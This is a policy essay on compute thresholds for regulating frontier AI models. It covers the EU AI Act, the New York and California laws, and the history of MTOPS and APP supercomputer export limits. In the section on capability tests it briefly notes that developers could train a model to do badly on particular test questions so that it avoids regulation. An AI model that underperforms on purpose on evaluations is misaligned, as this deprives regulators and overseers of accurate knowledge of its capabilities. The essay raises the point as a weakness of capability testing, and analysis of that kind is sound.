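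The Commission can still change the threshold alone through a delegated act, and early in 2026 that seemed fairly likely. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal list of the year's priorities included a review of the compute threshold. The list gave low priority to the criteria for designating individual models as systemic risks, as Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) also noted. But according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), the Commission had still not committed to an update in April, even though tens of models were about to pass 10^25 and it would gain its enforcement powers in August.

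The Commission appears not to have adopted or proposed a delegated act by early December. National representatives met as the AI Board on 18 November and discussed technological developments, among other topics. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions no change to the threshold in its account of the meeting. Attention had meanwhile turned to enforcement, and the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents.

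### What 10^26 would change in Europe

If the Commission raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, matching the American figure, providers of models between the two would no longer have to notify the Commission, evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents or meet the Act's security requirements. They would still have the lighter documentation and copyright duties that apply from 10^23 upwards.

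| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Presumed systemic risk at 10^25? | At 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3–4.1 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10^25 (very uncertain) | Probably | Probably not |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 (range 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26) | Yes | Probably not |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8–4.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
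| Claude Opus 4 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Uncertain |

Llama is the clearest case because Meta published the inputs to the calculation. The Austrian regulator RTR also puts its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini Ultra are outside estimates.

All the models in the table went on the market before August 2025, so their providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the increase took effect before then, some providers would never have to meet the systemic-risk duties for those models. Probably few people would regret this for GPT-4, which is now well behind the frontier.

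Newer models are a harder case. If efficiency has improved 2.5-fold a year since 2023, a model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP today has about 160 times the effective compute of one trained with 10^25 FLOP when the EU chose its threshold. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would also leave out the Chinese models most likely to cross 10^25. On the assumptions used earlier, training Zhipu's delayed GLM-5.5 would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. To reach 10^26 in four months, a developer would need about 24,000 H100s, with a combined TPP more than 30 times the American limit on remote access. American export rules would therefore do much to determine whether Chinese models face the EU's strictest duties.

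The European Commission could still add individual models to the category. It says on its help pages that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in such a designation. This is a useful safeguard, especially for models built to act as agents, but it moves the work from the provider to the Commission, which would have to find the model and justify the designation itself. It would also be relying on criteria whose further development it has given low priority. If it raises the threshold, it should finish those criteria first.

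Raising the European threshold to 10^26 would also give the Commission only about two years before as many models were covered again. On the median forecast, the change would cut the number of models above the threshold from 77 to 24 at the end of 2026, but 81 would be above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

### The risks of changing and of waiting

The case for raising the European threshold is strong if the Commission takes the Act's comparison with the most advanced models literally. If the effective compute of the largest models grows tenfold a year and better algorithms account for a factor of 2.5, then actual training compute grows fourfold a year. A threshold that had kept pace with that growth since 2023 would now be about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. But GPT-5 showed that a model can now be among the most advanced without being among the largest.

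Waiting to change the threshold does fairly little harm in Europe. The duties fall on companies that can afford runs costing tens of millions of dollars, and a provider with an ordinary model can argue for an exemption. The main burden is on the Commission, whose staff would spend time on models that don't need their attention. That burden will grow if the forecast is right, but a list of about ten companies seems manageable for now. An exemption process could help more than a new threshold. Arnold and Bernardo suggest releasing a model from the duties if it has fallen out of use, or if it has not contributed to the relevant risk after months on the market.

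Changing the threshold too often makes it hard for developers to plan. They choose the size of a large run months in advance, and a developer that planned for 9 × 10^24 FLOP to stay below the threshold could end up above it if the threshold were lowered halfway through. Fixed review dates and a notice period would solve most of this problem, but regulators could not then use the threshold to respond to the chip market. The one-year contract price of an H100 rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, a period about as long as Parliament and the Council could take to consider a single delegated act. Regulators would do better to follow slower trends, such as efficiency and the total supply of compute.

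Lobbying is a more serious problem, because the pressure comes mostly from one side. France, Germany and CCIA all asked for a higher European threshold. In California, CCIA and other groups also opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it, and the bill lost the Attorney General's updating power along with several other provisions. A company that would escape duties under a higher threshold has a clear reason to lobby, but the people who might be harmed by a model just below the threshold usually don't know that the model exists. Published criteria help, because an official who has to explain an increase in terms of risk can't easily justify it by the needs of local companies.

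Raising the EU's number to 10^26 would reduce the difference between European and American law but not remove it, because the EU has no revenue test and counts synthetic training data, which the state laws may not count. A federal increase could create a new difference between state and federal law. If the FRONTIER Act passed and the Under Secretary later chose 10^27, California's department would have to recommend the same number, unless it found that number inconsistent with the purposes of SB 53. Until the legislatures acted, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier model in three states but not under federal law. Trahan's November outline would let the state laws stand in that case if they protected the public more.

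Waiting is riskier for California than for the EU, because the models just below California's threshold become more capable each year and nobody can designate them as covered. Even if the legislature lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, the revenue test would keep most small companies out of the heavier duties, so the change would mostly add models from companies that already have compliance staff. The department's criteria don't rule out a lower threshold, and a new fixed number would meet its tests of simplicity and early notice as well as the current one does.

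## Replacing the metric

If a measure no longer tracks what lawmakers care about, changing the threshold doesn't help, and they need a different measure, such as a model's cost, its test results or the size of its developer. New York changed its measures within months of passing its AI law. The closest older example is the US limit on supercomputer exports, which switched from one measure of computing speed to another in 2006.

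### The limit on supercomputer exports

From 1991, American exporters rated each computer in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. They needed a licence to sell a computer above a certain rating to countries such as China or Russia. Like today's chip limits, this limit applied to speed, not total computation. It went out of date quickly because ordinary computers kept getting faster. The table shows the increases in the limit, as set out for Congress in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

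| Year | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The figures from 1996 to February 2000 are for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia; military buyers there faced lower limits. The limit roughly doubled every year for a decade. By 2004, most new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the 1992 limit.

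Officials mostly based each new limit on which computers would soon be on sale. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, computer makers expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so officials set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. The Federal Register (2000) justified the new level by the "widespread commercial availability" of such computers.

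This method relied on industry forecasts. In January 2002 the government raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 because it expected ten named companies to be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors within months. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that only one of the ten, Unisys, was making such a server when auditors contacted them that spring.

The limit also lost its connection to military risk. Defense Department officials told GAO that the government chose 190,000 MTOPS based on the market and on what it thought it could control. Computers at or below that level could meet 98% of the department's own military computing needs. A training-compute threshold would lose its connection to risk in the same way if regulators raised it only to keep the number of covered companies small.

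### The switch of 2006

MTOPS also ranked computers badly, and raising the limit could not fix that. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange it with other processors. In 1997 a meeting of government, industry and academic experts found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. The formula also counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could do very quickly. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), counting these operations overstated the scientific ability of ordinary machines by up to a factor of two.

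Clusters were a bigger problem. By 1999 engineers had linked ordinary computers into systems that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the limit for a single machine was still well below 28,000. A buyer could get the power of a restricted computer by linking many unrestricted ones.

A government advisory committee considered several replacements. One was counting processors, but computer engineers couldn't agree on what a processor was. Another was a standard speed test called Linpack, but its results varied with the computer's operating system. Other experts suggested requiring a licence for any machine fast enough to join the list of the world's 500 most powerful computers, an early version of the moving threshold that Kumar and Manning tested for AI models.

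The government chose a formula called adjusted peak performance, or APP:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is the peak speed of each processor in trillions of 64-bit operations per second. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The weights roughly reflect how much closer vector supercomputers got to their peak speed on real work. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), and the new limit was 0.75 WT.

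The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) rates one processor in a Cray XT3, a large non-vector supercomputer, at 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT, so a machine with 481 of them exceeds the limit. It rates a processor in Cray's X1E, a vector supercomputer, at about 0.0163 WT, so 47 exceed it.

APP was easier to calculate than MTOPS and better at picking out specialised machines, but it still underrated clusters. A cluster linked by an ordinary network such as Ethernet gets the rating of its fastest single computer. An XT3 with 1,024 processors rates 1.6 WT, more than twice the limit, but 1,024 processors of the same speed spread across 256 computers and linked by Ethernet rate only 0.006 WT. The old formula had a similar exception. Officials had in practice settled for controlling specialised machines that few companies could make, because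 they couldn't control computing power in general.

The switch sharply reduced the number of computers that needed a licence. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that 28 of 29 computers the Commerce Department had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002 would not have needed a licence under the new limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed to Chinese clusters that already had comparable power, but GAO couldn't establish why officials had preferred 0.75 WT to other levels, because they hadn't documented how they chose it.

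Regulators then had to raise the new limits too. In 2006 the limit for technology and software used to develop computers was 0.04 WT. By 2020 the software limit in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749* (2020) was 15 WT, 375 times as high. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised the main limit for computers after an international agreement in December 2009, and the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) records another increase. APP has nevertheless lasted 20 years, and AMD (2026) was still publishing APP values for its server processors in April.

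### New York's two definitions

The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million. The Act also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, regardless of how much compute the distilled model used.

Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She signed it after the legislature agreed to amend it. The March 2026 amendment kept the operation count and removed the cost test and the distillation clause.

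The amendment also changed which developers have the heavier duties. Cooley notes that the original Act applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The new version uses California's test of $500 million in annual revenue.

| Case | Act as signed in December 2025 | Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
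| Small model distilled from a frontier model | Frontier model | Not a frontier model |
| Model above 10^26 operations that cost $90 million | Not a frontier model | Frontier model |
| Developer with $200 million in frontier compute costs and $100 million in revenue | Full duties | Lighter duties |

Distilled models below 10^26 operations are therefore the only models that the amendment removed from the law's scope. In the earlier distillation example, the original Act would have counted the small model as a frontier model if its parent had cost more than $100 million. The amended Act doesn't cover the small model, because its own training compute is 0.3% of the threshold.

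The distillation clause would mainly have reached the smaller versions that large companies make from their own leading models, because the Act's duties fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total. A start-up that spent a few million dollars distilling another company's model would have had no duties.

MultiState believes both versions of New York's law cover the most advanced developers, which is probably right. But the distillation clause was the only part of the American frontier laws that could have covered a model below 10^26 operations. Cravath reports that an Arizona bill, HB 4098, uses New York's original criteria, including distillation.

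### What happens when chip prices double

One way to compare the possible measures is to see how each responds to the same change in chip supply. Suppose a developer uses 8-bit numbers to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations on H100-class chips. At 40% utilisation, each chip performs 8 × 10^14 of these operations per second, so the run takes about 42 million chip-hours. The developer has $300 million in annual revenue and has spent $750 million on AI development over the past three years, including $450 million on chips.

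The price of a chip-hour then rises from $2 to $4. The developer pays it and trains exactly the same model.

| Measure | At $2 per chip-hour | At $4 per chip-hour | Does coverage change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 operations | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | No, covered at both prices |
| Compute cost above $100 million | $83 million | $167 million | Yes, becomes covered |
| Annual revenue above $500 million | $300 million | $300 million | No, not covered at either price |
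| AI spending of at least $1 billion in 36 months | $750 million | $1.2 billion after three years | Yes, becomes covered after 20 months |
| Tested capability | Same score | Same score | No |
| Designation by a regulator | Same evidence | Same evidence | No |

#### Training cost

The cost test starts to cover this developer even though its model and compute haven't changed. A smaller price rise than the one in the example would be enough, because the run costs $100 million once chips reach $2.40 an hour. The run would have cost $71 million at the H100 contract price of October 2025 ($1.70), $98 million at the March 2026 price ($2.35), and $114 million at the October 2026 rental price ($2.74). A $100 million test would therefore have begun to cover the model sometime after March 2026.

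New York's original Act covered a training run only if it exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost. At $2 per chip-hour, a developer training in 8 bits could perform 1.44 × 10^26 operations for $100 million, so New York's effective threshold for that developer was 44% higher than California's. Above $2.88 per chip-hour, the two states' thresholds were the same, because every run above 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million.

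A cost test works better for a developer with a fixed budget. The earlier developer with $150 million to spend fell below 10^26 operations when the price doubled, but a cost test of $100 million would still have covered it. Cost is useful for exempting small firms because it is a good measure of what a company can afford, though it is a worse measure of what the model can do.

Lawmakers would also have to decide which price to use. A cloud company that owns shares in a developer might rent it chips at a discount, and a developer that owns its chips pays no rent at all. A standard market price would treat all developers equally, but it would make coverage depend directly on the chip market.

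#### Revenue

Revenue is the easiest of these measures to check, since companies already keep audited accounts. Chip prices also barely affect it. The main exception is a developer that rents out chips, or has an affiliate that does. For example, a company might earn $200 million from its own products while its affiliate earns $200 million from renting out chips. If rents double and the affiliate sells the same number of chip-hours, their combined revenue rises from $400 million to $600 million, which is over the $500 million limit.

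#### Total AI spending

The FRONTIER Act's spending test would apply to this developer because its model is above 10^26 operations and it has more than $50 million in revenue. The developer spends $12.5 million a month on chips, so when the price doubles, each month adds another $12.5 million to its 36-month total, which reaches $1 billion after 20 months. The developer would then have the bill's heavier duties. Because the test covers 36 months of spending, a brief shortage would probably not change the result, but a lasting one would.

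The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts money spent on security and evaluation as well as on training, so a developer that spends more on making its models safe moves closer to triggering the heavier duties. The European compute count avoids this by leaving out evaluations.

The definition also counts money paid for assets, even if the company spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. A developer that bought $900 million of training chips would apparently count the whole sum at once. The purchase would drop out of the total after 36 months, even if the developer was still training on the chips.

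#### Tested capability

A capability test gives the same result at both prices because the model is the same. It also measures something closer to what lawmakers want to know. Arnold and Bernardo recommend using compute as the initial filter and then testing the capabilities of the models it selects, because capabilities track risk more closely than compute does but are harder to define and measure.

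A test score still depends partly on compute, because a model that can reason for longer or make more attempts usually scores higher. The rules therefore have to specify how much compute the model may use during the test. If they allow a fixed amount of money per attempt, a doubling of chip prices halves the compute available and could lower the score. If they allow a fixed number of operations, chip prices have no effect, but the capability test then needs its own compute count.

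The arguments about Linpack also apply to tests of AI models. According to GAO, some industry representatives doubted that companies would ever agree on a benchmark and warned that computer designers could find ways around any the government chose. AI developers have more room to do this than computer makers did, because they can train a model to do badly on a particular kind of question. A model's score also depends on the instructions and tools that testers give it, much as a Linpack result depended on the operating system.

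#### Designation by a regulator

A regulator that names models or companies individually doesn't need a numerical threshold, so chip prices don't affect whom it covers. Higher chip prices could still affect its work by making models more expensive to test.

The supercomputer rules included a form of designation, in which the Commerce Department published a list of foreign organisations that it considered likely to help develop weapons of mass destruction, and exporters needed a licence to sell to them. This extra control could still fail. GAO describes a listed computing facility in India that advertised clusters made from workstations and commercially available connections.

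Designation also gives developers less warning than a numerical threshold does. Cravath argues that the criteria for regulating a model must be clear, because a test with many qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. That is a good reason not to use designation alone, but a weaker objection to the European arrangement, in which a number covers most of the regulated models and designation is for exceptions.

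### Regulating developers instead of models

A law could apply to developers directly, based on their revenue or spending, instead of to individual models based on training operations or test scores. This would avoid many of the difficulties of counting training compute. Regulators wouldn't have to decide whether private training text counts, or whether two specialised versions of a model are one model. A developer couldn't escape its duties by moving compute from training a model to running it.

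Many of the duties already concern the whole company. New York requires large developers to send the state, every three months, a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. A company's security against theft, its procedures for reporting incidents and its treatment of employees who raise concerns also affect every model it makes. Applying these duties model by model adds paperwork without much benefit.

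The main objection to a revenue test is that a company's size is a poor guide to the danger of its models. Arnold and Bernardo argue that the particular challenges of foundation models come from the models and not from their creators, who vary considerably. A revenue test alone would cover a bank with $10 billion in revenue that trains a small model to answer customers' questions, but miss a company of 30 people that distils a strong hacking model from a larger one.

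The American laws don't cover the bank because a developer must also meet the compute test. The revenue test can therefore only reduce a developer's duties. It can't extend them to the small company, whose model is below the compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act's spending test has the same limitation.

Company size is therefore more useful for deciding how much a developer must do than for deciding which models need attention. Capable models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations need a trigger that applies even when the compute threshold doesn't. New York's distillation clause, a capability test or designation could each work. Adding one would keep the compute threshold and so avoid most of the drawbacks of replacing it.

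### The costs of switching

#### Comparison over time

Replacing the metric makes it hard to tell whether the number of covered models has changed because of the industry or the rule. In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security converted some of its minor limits by finding a chip with the same rating under the old formula, calculating that chip's APP and rounding up. For example, a limit of 6 MTOPS corresponded roughly to Intel's 386 processor and became 0.00001 WT. A different type of chip could have produced a different limit, because the two formulas ranked chips differently.

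There is no fixed rate for converting operations to dollars either. The earlier estimates of the cost of 10^26 operations ranged from $69 million to $280 million. If California replaced its threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $100 million, existing forecasts of how many models the law will cover would no longer apply, and regulators couldn't easily compare one year with the next. Asking developers to report both operations and cost for a few years could reduce the problem.

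#### New ways to stay below the threshold

Each measure encourages a different kind of avoidance. Developers can stay below a compute threshold by stopping a run early, which Cravath warns could leave models more prone to errors. They could stay below a cost threshold by getting discounts from friendly suppliers, and below a 36-month spending threshold by timing large purchases.

A new measure can also miss things by accident. APP gives a rating of zero to any processor that can't do 64-bit arithmetic, however fast it is with shorter numbers. In 2006 that seemed like an improvement, because short operations had inflated the old ratings. But AI developers now do most of their training in 16 bits or fewer, so a fast AI chip could have a very low APP. The 2022 export rules therefore used another measure, total processing performance, to identify such chips.

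#### Doubt about who is covered

Replacing MTOPS took more than ten years. A study for the Commerce and Defense Departments called it a poor measure in 1995, and GAO reported in 2000 that experts considered it "outdated and invalid". In January 2001 President Clinton supported ending the controls because they lacked a meaningful standard. But Congress had written MTOPS into a defence law, and the Commerce Department said in 2002 that replacing it would require changing that law, so exporters had to keep using it in the meantime.

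The Bureau of Industry and Security corrected four errors in the new rule eight days after publishing it. It made further changes in *Corrections to Rule that Implemented the New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2007) and *Additional Corrections to the Rule That Implemented the New Formula* (2007), the second of which dealt with a licence exception. It published its guide to calculating APP eight months after the rule took effect. The bureau admitted that officials had repeatedly overlooked an old limit of 500 MTOPS in one part of the regulations while raising the others.

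The uncertainty did not last as long in New York. In early January 2026, a company planning to distil a small model faced a signed law that covered the model and a new bill that would exempt it. The state settled the question in March, nine months before the amended law takes effect.

#### Differences between jurisdictions

Governments that share a measure can end up with different rules if one of them changes it alone. When the United States raised its supercomputer limit to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, still had a limit of 28,000. American companies could then sell a wider range of computers without a licence than their foreign competitors. State Department officials worried that acting alone would make future agreements harder to reach. The group agreed to the higher limit that December, according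 to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

The switch to APP went more smoothly because the member countries agreed on the formula first. The United States and Japan proposed it in 2005, the other members accepted it in December, and the American rule followed four months later. The EU and the American states don't have a similar arrangement for AI thresholds.

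American law would be inconsistent even if the states changed nothing. Cravath notes that a Treasury Department rule on investment in Chinese AI companies, in effect since January 2025, prohibits some deals involving systems trained with more than 10^25 operations and requires notice of others above 10^23. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the developer in the price example would become a "large frontier developer" under federal law after 20 months of higher prices, but would still be below the revenue limit in California, New York and Illinois.

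Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* suggests that the amendment may make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. That benefit would come from adopting California's tests, and New York gave up its distillation clause to adopt them.
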